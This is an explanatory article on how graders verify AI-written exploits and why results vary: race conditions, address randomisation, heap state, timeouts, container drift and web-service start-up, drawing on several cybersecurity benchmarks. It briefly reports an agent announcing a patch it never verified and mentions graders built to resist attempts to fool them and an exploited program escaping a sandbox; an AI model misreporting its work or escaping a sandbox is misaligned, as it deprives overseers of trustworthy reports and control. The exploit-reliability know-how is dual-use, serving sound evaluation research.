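# Nondeterminism and environment drift in automated exploit verification

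## How an exploit is checked by running it, and how the check can vary

In automated exploit verification, software tests a claim that a program has a security flaw, or vulnerability, by running an attack against the program and recording whether it worked. More and more of these claims come from AI agents, which are language models that read code, run commands and act on the output. An agent can support its claim with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or script meant to prove the vulnerability exists by triggering it. It can also submit an exploit in the strict sense, which uses the vulnerability to achieve a concrete effect, such as running unauthorised code. "Exploit" is also the general word for anything an agent submits for checking.

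Running the exploit is a better test than reading the agent's account of it. In *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), Shi, Rheem and colleagues examined 200 attempts by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 and found that in some of the failed attempts, the agent announced a working patch it had never verified. But the same exploit can give different results minutes apart because of timing or memory layout, or months apart because someone updated a library.

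### The verification loop

In *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, Yan finds that most tests of this kind have a target inside a sandbox, some information about the target for the agent, a set of tools, and a grader. The target is the vulnerable program, service or operating-system kernel. The grader is the code that runs the exploit, observes the target and returns a verdict of confirmed, rejected or inconclusive.

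*CyberGym* (2026), by Wang, Shi and colleagues, is a benchmark that tests agents on 1,507 past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. The agent receives the source code from before the fix and a short description of the bug. It writes an input file and submits it through a script. A container, an isolated environment with its own files, runs the target program on that input. The agent gets back the exit code and the printed output, and can revise the file and submit again. In one case, the bug was in how GraphicsMagick, an image-processing program, read an animation format. The agent's first file produced exit code 0 and no crash. The agent altered the file slightly, and the next attempt produced exit code 1 and a report that the program had read past the end of a block of memory.

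### What counts as success

The simplest signal is a sanitizer crash. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler builds into a program to stop it and report an error when it misuses memory or breaks a similar rule. Without these checks, a program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer often keeps running, and the error goes unnoticed. CyberGym-E2E, a set of 920 tasks in which an agent finds a bug, triggers it and fixes it, accepts any sanitizer crash at its first stage. Shi and colleagues point out that logic errors, injection flaws and web vulnerabilities cause no such crash and need another signal.

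A crash is also weak evidence of what caused it. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent writes its own test program with a buffer overflow in it, and a grader that looks only for a crash credits the agent with a find. This is a false confirmation, a success verdict for an invalid or unrelated exploit. Real cases are not rare. *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 344 bugs in two browser engines and the Linux kernel. On V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, the best agent produced a crash on 58 tasks, but the researchers could trace the crash to the bug in question on only 49 of them.

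A differential check runs the same input on the vulnerable and fixed versions and confirms the exploit only if the vulnerable version alone fails. CyberGym, by Wang and colleagues, uses this rule, which ties the crash to whatever the patch changed. Its mistakes tend to be rejections of valid exploits. When Lee and colleagues applied a strict form of the check to 464 successes that their own review had accepted, it rejected 204. In some cases the fixed version had stopped with a harmless error code, and in others the infrastructure had failed or the historical patch had left a related crash reachable. The figure probably overstates the problem for CyberGym itself, because the strict form required the fixed version to exit cleanly, while CyberGym requires only that it not trigger a sanitizer crash.

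Neither signal shows that an attacker could gain anything from the bug. To test this, a benchmark can plant a secret flag, a string that only a successful attack can read. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) generates a flag for each target and puts it where only unauthorised code can reach it. An agent is very unlikely to produce the right string by accident, but it may get it through a different vulnerability than the intended one.

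The choice of signal also affects which build is tested. Sanitizers halt a program at its first memory error, before an attack can continue, so the ordinary programs in ExploitGym run without them. An input's crash rate on a sanitizer build therefore poorly predicts how often a full exploit will retrieve a flag from a normal build, where the exploit must complete several steps and can fail at any of them.

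### Images and containers

To rerun an exploit on the same target, an evaluator must be able to restore that target. Most benchmarks do this with images, which are stored bundles of files containing the target, the libraries it depends on, and any tools the agent or grader needs. A container is a running instance of an image. Deleting the container and starting another from the same image restores the original files. Each image in *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) contains the source code of V8 at the vulnerable revision, five builds of the vulnerable version, four builds of the fixed version, and a set of build tools and debuggers.

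*ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) provides 12,276 images, a vulnerable and a fixed one for each of 6,138 bugs, and a single command replays a crash. To meet its standard of reproducibility, one must also be able to rebuild the program from source and trigger the bug again. Replaying a stored image and rebuilding from source can give different results, because the image keeps the exact files while a rebuild repeats build steps that may fetch different packages this year than last year.

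A container image holds only files. The container uses the kernel and processor of its host, the machine it runs on, so the same image can behave differently on two hosts. For tasks where the kernel is the target, an ordinary container is not enough, so SEC-bench Pro boots a virtual machine with its own kernel.

### The trigger rate

Suppose a grader runs one PoC ten times, each time in a new container from the same image, and the target crashes in seven of the runs. The PoC is valid because it has crashed the target, but it is unreliable, and a grader that ran it only once would have had roughly a three in ten chance of rejecting it. The trigger rate *p* is the probability that one run of a valid exploit has its intended effect in a given environment. Here the estimate of *p* is about 0.7, with a wide exact 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.93.

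Many file-parsing bugs probably have a trigger rate at or very near 1, so one run is often enough to grade an exploit for them. Bugs that depend on timing may need more. When syzbot, Google's automated service for finding Linux kernel bugs, searches for the change that introduced a bug, it runs ten tests on each kernel revision and marks the revision as bad if any of them crashes. It does this because, according to its documentation, many of the bugs are hard-to-trigger races, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. ClusterFuzz is the system behind Google's fuzzing (automated testing with masses of random inputs). Its guide *Fixing a bug* treats test cases that do not reproduce reliably as unimportant, unless the same crash turns up very often. That is a sensible way to ration developers' time, but a grader that followed the same rule would reject valid exploits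 for having a low trigger rate.

### Three sources of variation

The trigger rate depends on both the exploit *x* and the environment *E*, so we can write it as *p*(*x*, *E*). This notation makes it fairly easy to distinguish the ways a check can vary.

If someone repeats the whole evaluation, *x* usually changes because the agent's sampling produces a different exploit. If they rerun a saved exploit in the same environment, *x* and *E* stay the same, but the result can still differ whenever *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. This variation is run-to-run nondeterminism. Environment drift occurs when the software, hardware or services around the target change before the saved exploit is rerun, which changes *E* and may change *p*. As Lee and Brumley write, "an exploit today may not work tomorrow".

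The literature often groups these sources of variation together. Abdelnabi and colleagues discuss unpredictable agents and unreliable external data sources under one heading, "runtime uncertainty". Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) separate the sources in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They attribute random choices by the model to the agent, delays and rate limits to the environment, timeouts and retries to the evaluation framework, and loose answer-matching to the scoring function. But their experiments repeat the entire evaluation, up to 64 times per question, so a difference between two trials could have come from any of these sources.

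The best measurement of the agent's share of the variation has the same difficulty. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents on 500 programming tasks, ten times for each configuration. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls how randomly a model picks its next word) to zero did not remove the variation. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to different solutions. The tasks were bug fixes graded by unit tests, so the numbers may not apply to exploits. Bjarnason and colleagues also acknowledge that tools and timing in the environment contributed to the variation.

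A small calculation shows how much such a design can hide. Let *P* be the trigger rate of whatever exploit the agent happens to write, with *P* = 0 for an invalid one, and suppose the grader makes one run and never confirms an invalid exploit. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the verdict is

Var(verdict) = Var(*P*) + E[*P*(1 − *P*)]

where Var(*P*) is the agent's contribution and E[*P*(1 − *P*)] is the contribution of run-to-run nondeterminism. Take an agent that writes the seven-in-ten PoC half the time and a useless one the other half. It passes 35% of its evaluations, and the variance is 0.2275. Of that, 0.1225 comes from the agent and 0.105 from nondeterminism, so nearly half of what looks like an erratic agent is really an erratic check. Repeating the whole evaluation yields only the total. To separate the parts, someone has to save the exploits and run each of them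 again.

What counts as nondeterminism depends on how the environment is defined. If the environment is the image, the launch settings and the host, anything that can vary while those stay the same is nondeterminism, such as thread order or memory addresses. A database record left over from an earlier run is a borderline case, because its effects look like nondeterminism until the evaluator knows the record is there and can treat it as a change in the environment.

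The distinction is hardest to apply to an exploit that passed last month and fails today. If its trigger rate is still 0.7, it will fail three times in ten, so one failure needs no special explanation. If the evaluator reruns it and it fails again, that second failure had probability 0.3 if nothing has changed and 1 if an update took the rate to zero, which favours drift by a little over three to one. For an exploit whose original rate was only 0.1, the ratio is ten to nine, so the second failure is almost no evidence of drift. If the rerun succeeds, the exploit can still work, but an update may have lowered its rate, for example from 0.95 to 0.3.

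A single rerun therefore cannot distinguish nondeterminism from environment drift. If last month's environment is still available, the exploit can be run repeatedly there and in today's environment to compare the trigger rates. Seven crashes in ten runs in the old environment and none in ten in the new one would be good evidence of drift, because if the rate had not changed, a split at least that lopsided would occur about three times in a thousand, by Fisher's exact test.

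Kernel developers regularly find that they cannot repeat a crash. According to the documentation of syzbot, a service that reports kernel bugs, the most likely reason is a slightly different setup, but subtle races may also be why syzbot's own C programs sometimes fail to trigger a bug. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, *Making syzbot reports more developer friendly*, state that syzbot retests each reproducer (a program that triggers a bug) every 100 days and revokes those that no longer work. This clears out fixed bugs, but a reproducer could also fail the retest because the environment has drifted or a race happened not to occur.

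### Why open-ended detection is the hardest setting

All of this is easier when a working exploit already exists. In a reproduction task, where the agent has to trigger a known bug, the benchmark holds a reference PoC, and CyberGym reran each of its reference PoCs before admitting the task. If the agent's exploit fails, the evaluator can test the environment with a control run, which is a run of an exploit already known to work. If the reference PoC also fails, the evaluator has reason to suspect the environment.

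In open-ended detection, the agent may report any vulnerability it finds. *SWE-Test* (2026) criticizes CyberGym for crediting only one disclosed vulnerability per task, since real discovery is not limited to a known vulnerability. The criticism is fair, but having a known vulnerability is also what makes a failed run interpretable. A new finding has no reference exploit and usually no fix, so the differential check is usually unavailable too. If the exploit fails, the bug may not exist, the exploit may not reach it, the exploit may work but have missed this time, or the environment may be broken. A control run with a different bug can rule out a target program that does not start or a sanitizer that does not report, but it cannot show that the environment meets the conditions this particular bug needs.

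Successful runs also need further checking. Wang and colleagues gave agents the latest versions of 431 projects and no bug descriptions. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities by hand. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, from which they confirmed 7.

CyberGym-E2E handles the missing fix by having the agent write one. The agent's PoC must crash the program before the agent's patch is applied but not after, and the project's own tests must still pass. GPT-5.4 met these conditions on 65.9% of the tasks, but its patch also stopped the reference PoC on only 22.2% of them all. In about two thirds of its successes, the agent had probably found something other than the reference bug. Some of the gap may come from shallow patches, which prevent the crash at the point where it occurs without fixing the underlying defect. When the agent has found a different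 bug, the reference PoC is of little use as a control, because it triggers another flaw and might still crash the target after the agent's own exploit has stopped working.

ExploitGym gives the agent an input that triggers the vulnerability, but for many of its tasks it has no working exploit to serve as a reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the vulnerabilities may not be exploitable at all, in which case no number of reruns would produce the flag.

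## Race conditions, timing and memory layout

A program that does one thing at a time, reads the same input and starts from the same memory gives the same result on every run. When an exploit works on only some runs in a freshly restored environment, the runs usually differ in the order in which concurrent operations happened, or in where the target's data sat in memory and what that memory held.

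### Why a race condition triggers only sometimes

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example of an order that changes between runs. In its script, three background processes each write one letter (X, Y or Z) into a pipe, which is a channel between processes, and another command reads what arrives. The script doesn't fix the order of the letters. The order depends on the scheduler, the part of the operating system that controls which process runs on which processor core and for how long, and the scheduling may differ from one run to the next.

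A race condition is a vulnerability if one possible order of operations makes the program misuse memory or skip a check. For example, a server might handle a client's session with two threads, which are streams of execution that share memory. Thread A answers requests and thread B handles logouts.

1. Thread A checks that the session record exists.
2. A moment later, thread A reads the record.
3. At some point, thread B frees the record, which makes its memory available for other uses.

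A use-after-free occurs if B frees the record between A's check and A's read, because A then uses memory that no longer belongs to the session. This gap is the race window, and it may last less than a microsecond. If B frees the record before the check, A finds no session and stops, and nothing goes wrong if B frees it after the read.

A PoC can start both operations but cannot control exactly when each takes effect. If the window lasts 1 microsecond and the free is equally likely to happen at any point in a 100-microsecond span that contains the window, the free lands in the window about once in 100 tries. More generally, the chance is roughly *w*/*T*, where *w* is the length of the window and *T* is the length of the span.

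A race is unlikely to trigger on any single try, so a PoC usually repeats the two racing operations in a loop until the target crashes or time runs out. Here an attempt is one pass through the loop, and a run is everything from the start of the exploit to the verdict. One run can contain thousands of attempts. The trigger rate *p* is per run, so it depends on both the chance per attempt and the number of attempts that fit in the run.

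### How the environment moves the rate

With two or more processor cores, threads A and B can run at the same moment, and the one-in-100 success rate applies. On a single core they take turns, so B can free the record inside the window only if the scheduler suspends A there. If the scheduler switches threads every 4 milliseconds, a 1-microsecond window contains a switch about once in 4,000 attempts. Each attempt is 40 times less likely to succeed, even though the bug and the PoC are the same.

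Other work on the machine can raise or lower an exploit's success rate. It may cause the scheduler to suspend thread A inside the window, which holds the window open for milliseconds, or it may delay thread B until the window has closed. *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports how often 17 real-world Linux kernel exploits succeeded on an idle system and on a busy one. The baseline versions, which leave out the measures experts add to make an exploit more reliable, had a mean success rate of 52% on the idle system and 26% on the busy one. Fifteen of the 17 did worse under load, including one that fell from 96% to 0.3%, but two did better, including one that rose from 0.7% to 48%. These exploits depend on the arrangement of kernel memory as well as on timing, so the figures combine the effects of load on both. An evaluator who checks an exploit on a quiet machine and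 again on a host shared with dozens of other jobs could easily get two different verdicts.

Virtual machines add a second scheduler. The host schedules each virtual processor and can suspend it at any instant, including during a race window. Some operations also take longer in a virtual machine because the host must intervene. An exploit's success rate on virtual hardware may therefore differ a lot from its rate on a physical device.

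*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) gives some evidence that a perfect score on a virtual device is a poor guide to how an exploit will perform on hardware. Shehada and Qian had an AI agent write 17 exploits for Android kernels on Cuttlefish, a virtual Android device, and then adapt nine of them to Google's Pixel phones. The agent got one exploit that had succeeded in all ten runs on Cuttlefish to pass on a Pixel 10, but not on a Pixel 9 under either of two Android releases. Shehada and Qian attribute the failures to differences in timing and scheduling. The exploit with the worst record on Cuttlefish, one success in ten runs, passed on both phones. The agent had modified the exploits for each phone, so these results do not compare one fixed exploit in two environments.

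Sanitizers change timing too, because they add a check to almost every memory access. AddressSanitizer, the usual choice for memory errors, makes many programs run about half as fast. *w*/*T* would stay the same if everything slowed by the same factor, but the sanitizer slows only the code compiled with it. If thread B's free depends on a timer or an incoming network packet, the window can grow to 2 microseconds while the span stays at 100, which doubles the chance per attempt to 2%. The slower program may also get through only half as many attempts before the timeout, which would nearly cancel the gain. If most of the added checks run outside the window, the program makes fewer attempts with no higher chance on each.

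### Timeouts and host speed

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *r*, a run of *n* attempts succeeds with probability

*p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

If an exploit wins its race on 2% of attempts and the grader's timeout allows 100 attempts, a run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. On a host half as fast, only 50 attempts fit into the same timeout and the probability drops to 64%, so the slower machine raises the false rejection rate from 13% to 36%.

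The effect of host speed depends on *r*. At 20% per attempt, success is almost certain with either 50 or 100 attempts. At 0.1%, the exploit succeeds in 9.5% of runs on the fast host and 4.9% on the slow one, so both graders will usually reject a valid exploit. The gap in percentage points is largest at intermediate values of *r*. Setting the timeout in attempts instead of seconds would remove the effect of speed on *n*, but *r* may still differ between hosts.

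A longer timeout does not always help, because a failed attempt may crash the target or leave its memory in a state where further attempts cannot work. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of ruining the target. Even with no time limit, only two thirds of runs would succeed, because the other third would ruin the target first. To learn more about such an exploit, the grader has to restore the target and start a new run.

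Mei and colleagues ran into the timeout problem when they tried ARVO's reproduction method on kernel bugs collected by syzbot. They randomly sampled 144 reports and set aside 44 whose source versions could no longer be reached from the main kernel tree. Their prototype reproduced 78 of the remaining 100. Two failed to build, and the other 20 built and ran but did not crash within the timeout. Mei and colleagues say these 20 were typically race conditions.

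A verdict of "rejected" would probably be wrong for most of those 20, since syzbot had reported each bug after a crash. "Inconclusive" fits better, because a run that reaches a fixed timeout without a crash could mean either that the race triggers once in 10,000 attempts or that the PoC never works on this kernel. The split between 20 and 2 is also specific to the kernel, which is a single project with a uniform build system. Its old versions are easier to build than those of many other programs, which leaves timing as the main obstacle.

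ARVO's main dataset leaves out most bugs that crash only some of the time. Mei and colleagues built it from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, and took only reports that the service had labelled as crashing every time. They say this excludes races with a narrow window. They also count crashes that cannot be triggered consistently as false positives in the OSS-Fuzz data, so a genuine race could be misclassified if it happens not to crash during one check. CyberGym draws on ARVO, and ExploitGym takes userspace tasks (those that target ordinary programs rather than the kernel) from CyberGym. If the PoCs in these tasks reproduce reliably, this filtering is part of the reason.

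### Randomised addresses

An exploit often depends on the memory address of a particular piece of code or data. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) makes that address hard to predict by placing the main regions of a program's memory at random positions each time the program starts. Kernel ASLR (KASLR) randomises the kernel's position at each boot. The exploit then has to find the address while it runs, or guess it.

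Suppose an exploit has to guess an address in which four bits are random. Those bits have 2^4 = 16 equally likely values, so the guess is right in one run out of 16 on average, a trigger rate of 6.25%. A grader that runs the exploit once will reject it 15 times out of 16. With 16 runs, the chance that all of them miss is still (15/16)^16, or 36%. An evaluator would need 47 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

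These numbers hold only if every run gets a new random layout. If a grader boots a virtual machine once and runs a kernel exploit in it ten times, the kernel stays at the same address, so the same guess is right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The evaluator would conclude that *p* is 1 or 0, when it is 1/16 over all boots. Ten runs in one boot sample the kernel's address only once, though they may still be separate samples of a race's outcome.

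Hard-coded addresses cause a similar confusion. An agent can read an address in its own debugger session and copy it into the exploit, which then works until the program or kernel restarts. If the memory layout is randomised, the address is almost certainly wrong after the restart, and the exploit fails. Someone who sees only a pass on Monday and a failure on Tuesday might suspect an update to the environment, when the cause is the new layout. If randomisation is off, the same exploit may pass every time until somebody rebuilds the target.

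Graders can expose this by testing on a system the agent has never touched. Shehada and Qian's grader installs each submitted app on a separate, freshly booted virtual device with a new secret in a protected file. The agent cannot access that device or its logs. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar safeguard in KEX-bench, a benchmark of 45 tasks on the Linux and Windows kernels. When a task requires the agent to read or overwrite kernel memory, the grader plants random values there and generates new ones at every boot, so a value copied from an earlier session is useless.

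Jang and colleagues also tested the grader by running its Linux checks 324 times on 108 cases, including attempts to fool it, and got the expected verdict every time. If a verdict on one of those tasks changes between runs, the cause is therefore probably the exploit or the kernel, so an evaluator can check those first.

### What the heap holds

Memory layout also varies for reasons other than deliberate randomisation. A program takes memory from its heap as it runs and returns it after use. Which free piece the allocator, the code that manages the heap, hands out next depends on what the program has allocated and freed so far.

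When a bug writes a few bytes past the end of a heap buffer, the effect depends on what is stored next to the buffer. If the neighbouring memory is free, the extra bytes may do nothing. If it holds another user's session record, they may change that user's permissions or crash the server later, in code unrelated to the bug. A single-threaded program that reads the same file repeats the same allocations, so its heap has the same layout on each run, apart from the random starting address. In a kernel or a server with many threads, unrelated activity also allocates memory in between, so the buffer's neighbour can be different on each run.

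Results can also vary when a program mistakenly reads memory before writing to it and gets data left over from earlier use. If the program treats that value as a length, a zero is harmless but a large number can cause a crash. Linux zeroes memory before giving it to a process, so a newly started program may read zeros where a server that has handled requests for an hour would read old data. Starting each run from a clean container usually makes results more consistent, but with this type of bug it may hide the crash every time.

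For a PoC, sanitizers remove much of this variation. AddressSanitizer surrounds each buffer with forbidden zones and delays the reuse of freed memory, so it usually catches a small overflow or a use-after-free regardless of what the memory contains. MemorySanitizer tracks uninitialized data and reports when the program acts on it. Neither helps much with a race, because the free must still happen within the race window to cause a detectable error. Full exploits have to run without sanitizers, so their results still depend on what the heap contains.

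### Measured rates for kernel exploits

The kernel combines all of these problems. Wang and colleagues give four reasons why agents find it the hardest part of ExploitGym. All processes share one kernel heap, so other processes constantly disturb the layout that an exploit depends on. Many kernel vulnerabilities are races whose timing the attacker cannot fully control. A change of version or configuration can alter the kernel's behaviour drastically, so an exploit has to fit a particular build. A crashed kernel also gives very little feedback. Heap noise and race timing make an exploit trigger less often even on an unchanged kernel, whereas sensitivity to the build means that environment drift can break it. The lack of feedback mainly affects the agent, but it also gives an evaluator little information about why a run failed.

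Shehada and Qian provide the most recent measurements of how often finished kernel exploits work. They ran each of their 17 exploits ten times, each time on a newly booted virtual device with a production phone's defences switched on. Seven exploits succeeded all ten times, five succeeded nine times, three eight times, one three times and one once. The median success rate was 90%, and 143 of the 170 runs succeeded. A grader that ran each exploit only once would, on average, have rejected nearly three of the 17 valid exploits.

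Ten runs are too few to estimate any single exploit's reliability precisely. For the seven exploits that succeeded every time, Shehada and Qian give a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. The exploit that worked once in ten runs could have a true success rate from about 2% to 40%. The data are enough to distinguish the two unreliable exploits from the seven perfect ones, but not to rank the fifteen that succeeded in at least eight runs.

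The rates also describe exploits after selection and repair. An exploit entered the set only after passing verification at least once, which favours high trigger rates. If its measured rate was below 80%, the agent got another chance to improve it. Five of the 17 exploits needed this further work. One of them improved from four successes in ten to ten in ten, while another stayed at three in ten after the most expensive effort. An agent's first submissions would probably be less reliable than the published median of 90%. The baseline exploits that Zeng and colleagues measured succeeded 52% of the time on average on an idle system. That may be closer to what a grader receives, although those exploits date from an earlier generation of kernels and the originals were written by people.

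In two of Shehada and Qian's 38 experiments, the agent had an exploit that worked on its development device but used up its budget before the exploit could pass on a clean device, so no success rate was measured. The results count both runs as failures. That is fair if the question is whether the agent demonstrated an attack that works from a clean start, but the runs are still good evidence that the bugs are exploitable.

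### Running with the defences on

Most of ExploitGym's headline results come from targets with the standard defences switched off. Wang and colleagues then took the tasks each model had solved and ran them again with the defences on. Three of the seven models, all from the spring of 2026 or earlier, kept some of their successes:

| Model | Userspace programs | V8 | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
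| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 |

The other four models had solved 38 tasks between them and kept none.

These numbers mix lower reliability with outright blocking, so they don't isolate the effect of randomisation on reliability. For userspace programs, the defences are ASLR and stack canaries, secret values that a program checks to detect certain overwrites. For V8, they are ASLR and a sandbox that confines the damage from a corrupted object. For the kernel, they are KASLR and a restriction on user namespaces, a feature through which ordinary processes can reach more of the kernel's code. A lucky guess can defeat randomisation, and Wang and colleagues report that some agents got past ASLR partly by guessing. But if the namespace restriction puts the vulnerable code out of reach, the trigger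 rate is zero no matter how many times the exploit is run.

Both effects appear in an exploit that GPT-5.4 wrote for V8. It ran unauthorised code and retrieved the flag with the defences off, but GPT-5.4 could not achieve this with them on. Wang and colleagues explain that ASLR kept the agent from working out addresses reliably, while sandboxing blocked later steps. An evaluator who saw only the failure could not tell which defence had caused it.

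Chance also plays a part, because only tasks that had succeeded the first time were run again, and a few of those would have failed on a second try even with nothing changed. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) gives an idea of how many. Its agents tried to reproduce 100 known kernel bugs twice under identical settings and succeeded on 56 the first time and 52 the second. Of the 56 first-time successes, 45 (80%) succeeded again. Jang and colleagues saw a similar spread when they repeated one full evaluation five times, with between 8 and 13 of 25 Linux tasks solved. In both studies the agent wrote new code each time, so much of this variation may come from the agent.

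Claude Mythos Preview kept 23% of its userspace successes, far below 80%. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so large a drop. Most of it must come from the defences. How much of that is lower reliability is unknown, because the published counts do not separate one defence from another. An evaluator could test this more precisely by using ExploitGym's switches to turn on one defence at a time and running each saved exploit repeatedly. Even then, an exploit written for a fixed layout may fail under ASLR because the agent had no reason to prepare for it.

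### Removing the variation at its source

Instead of measuring the variation, an evaluator can try to remove it, for example by recording a run and replaying it. rr, a free debugging tool for Linux, can record a program's execution and replay it as often as needed, with the same memory contents and addresses. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* that rr runs only one thread at a time and saves the points where it switches threads, along with everything the program receives from the kernel. During replay, it gives the program the saved data and switches threads at the same points.

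When a race is rare, an rr recording is valuable evidence. If a PoC crashes the target once in 50 runs and rr was recording at the time, a reviewer can replay the crash as often as necessary and trace it to its cause. However, repeated replays still count as one run when estimating the trigger rate, because the program only receives saved results and does not open files or contact the network again. The recording also cannot replace a run of the fixed version in a differential check, because it was made on the vulnerable version.

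Recording also changes the odds of catching the crash. *Lightweight User-Space Record And Replay* (2016), an earlier paper on rr, acknowledges that forcing all threads onto a single core can hide bugs that appear without rr. Bugs that arise because two cores see each other's writes in a different order cannot occur at all on a single core. Recording also slows the program down. In the tests by O'Callahan and colleagues, it made four of five workloads 1.5 to 1.8 times slower. The fifth, a parallel software build, took nearly eight times as long, and confining it to one core by itself made it more than three times slower. If a race PoC slowed down as much as that build, the 100 attempts in the timeout example would shrink to about 13, and the chance of success would fall from 87% to 23%, even if each attempt kept its 2% chance.

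rr has a "chaos mode" that pulls in the other direction. O'Callahan (2018), in *rr Chaos Mode Improvements*, describes it as a way to add nondeterminism during recording so that intermittent bugs show up more often. That suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a bug exists at all. The resulting success rate, however, applies to a schedule that rr has disturbed on purpose, and it should not stand in for the trigger rate on an ordinary system.

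rr also cannot replay an attack on the kernel, because it records ordinary programs and reproduces very little of the kernel's state. O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the recorded program will not try to subvert the recording, and they warn that a malicious one could use rr to escape from a sandbox. A successful exploit can turn a harmless target into such a program. A grader that uses rr would therefore need to run it inside a disposable virtual machine with reliable access to the processor's hardware counters.

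A fixed processor allocation is less intrusive. If every run gets the same number of cores, and no other job may use them, load from neighbouring jobs has much less influence on race timing and on the number of attempts per run. Fixing the number of cores without reserving them is not enough. Shehada and Qian gave each virtual device six virtual processors but ran experiments in parallel on one server when convenient, so the load on the physical processors may have varied between runs.

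The allocation also determines which trigger rate the evaluator measures. A single reserved core would give very steady results for the session race described earlier, but nearly all would be failures. Four cores might give a mixture of passes and failures closer to how the server behaves in practice. A single core is therefore the wrong setup if the claim concerns a server that normally runs on many cores. An evaluator who does not know the target's usual hardware could test on two or three allocations and report each rate separately, though this would take more runs.

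Switching address randomisation off is the simplest remedy, but also the one that most changes what the test measures. An exploit that needs a fixed address then finds it every time, and the one that guesses four bits succeeds always or never, instead of one time in 16, depending on whether its guess matches the fixed layout. Heap noise and thread timing still vary. Disabling randomisation is usually acceptable for a PoC, because the bug exists whatever the addresses are. For an exploit, a confirmed verdict may then apply only to a configuration that few people run. A grader can run the exploit once without randomisation to see whether its logic works, then several times with randomisation on and a fresh start each time to estimate how often it would succeed against a normally protected target.

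## Network and service state in web and multi-service targets

A web application usually consists of several communicating programs, such as a web server, a database and a mail service. An exploit against it is a series of network requests, and whether they work depends on each program's state at that moment. A file parser starts afresh every time a grader runs it, whereas a web application may have been running for an hour before the grader checks it.

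*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 tasks built from critical vulnerabilities in open-source web applications. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known flaws. In one task, the target is the publishing software WordPress with a course plugin that doesn't check whether a user may change data. The web server and database run in separate containers. The reference exploit gets past the login and deletes records, so it needs both containers running, a connection between them, and records to delete. Of the 40 applications, 24 have login pages and separate databases.

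### Service start-up

A container can start in a second while the database inside it needs a minute to load its tables. If the grader sends the exploit too soon, the web server returns an error page and the grader rejects a valid exploit. The usual remedy is a health check, a request that the environment repeats until the service responds properly. *cve bench*, a copy of CVE-Bench's code labelled version 0.1.0, repeats its checks every five seconds and allows up to 180 failures, which gives a slow application at least 15 minutes to become ready. Applications that need a database generally wait until the database has passed its own check.

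Passing a health check proves only that the service can answer one particular request. SuiteCRM, a customer-management program in the benchmark, appears to wipe its database during installation, so its start-up script waits for the health check to pass before adding the table of secret data that an agent may try to steal. The short delay between the two hardly matters to an agent that works for ten minutes, but a grader that replays a saved exploit as soon as the check passes could run it before the table exists.

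The grader can also start too early. Many of CVE-Bench's graders detect tampering by comparing two checksums, numbers computed from a database table's contents, one recorded at start-up and the other after the attack. If the application is still filling the table when the grader records the first checksum, the second will differ even if the agent did nothing. A comment in the grader for SeaCMS, a content-management program, describes this race, which the programmers avoided by hard-coding the checksum of a fresh database. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report that races between application and grader start-up had made some results nondeterministic. They fixed these races and adopted more cautious timeouts and retry counts, but do not say how many verdicts had been wrong.

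A differential check needs a second server to start on time. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses such a check on 40 vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Its grader runs the exploit on the vulnerable version, then starts a patched copy with its own server and database and runs the exploit there. If an agent submits a script that only deletes its own user's project, which the application allows, the script should succeed on both versions and the grader should reject it. But if the patched server is still starting, the request fails there, and the patch appears to have blocked an attack. A health check on the patched copy just before the run would prevent this false confirmation.

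### Database contents

BountyBench's targets include Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which has a flaw that lets one user delete another user's project. Zhang and colleagues wrote scripts to create its database tables and fill them with data, and the exploit task names the project to delete. If that project is missing, a valid exploit has nothing to delete, and a grader that checks only whether the project is absent at the end would confirm even an exploit that did nothing.

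A verification script can avoid both errors by creating the record just before it runs the exploit. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that rebuilds vulnerable software from its CVE entry and writes an exploit and a verification script. For another deletion flaw in Lunary, the script inserts a dataset with a known identifier and runs the exploit, which requests the dataset's deletion without logging in. The script then checks that the dataset is gone.

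Checking whether an exploit deleted a dataset can still go wrong if several runs share a database. If every run uses the same identifier and a failed run leaves the dataset behind, the database may reject the next run's insert as a duplicate. If the database crashes and comes back empty, the dataset will be gone without any unauthorised deletion. Using a new identifier for each run would prevent the duplicates, and checking for a second record that the exploit should leave alone would reveal that the database had been wiped.

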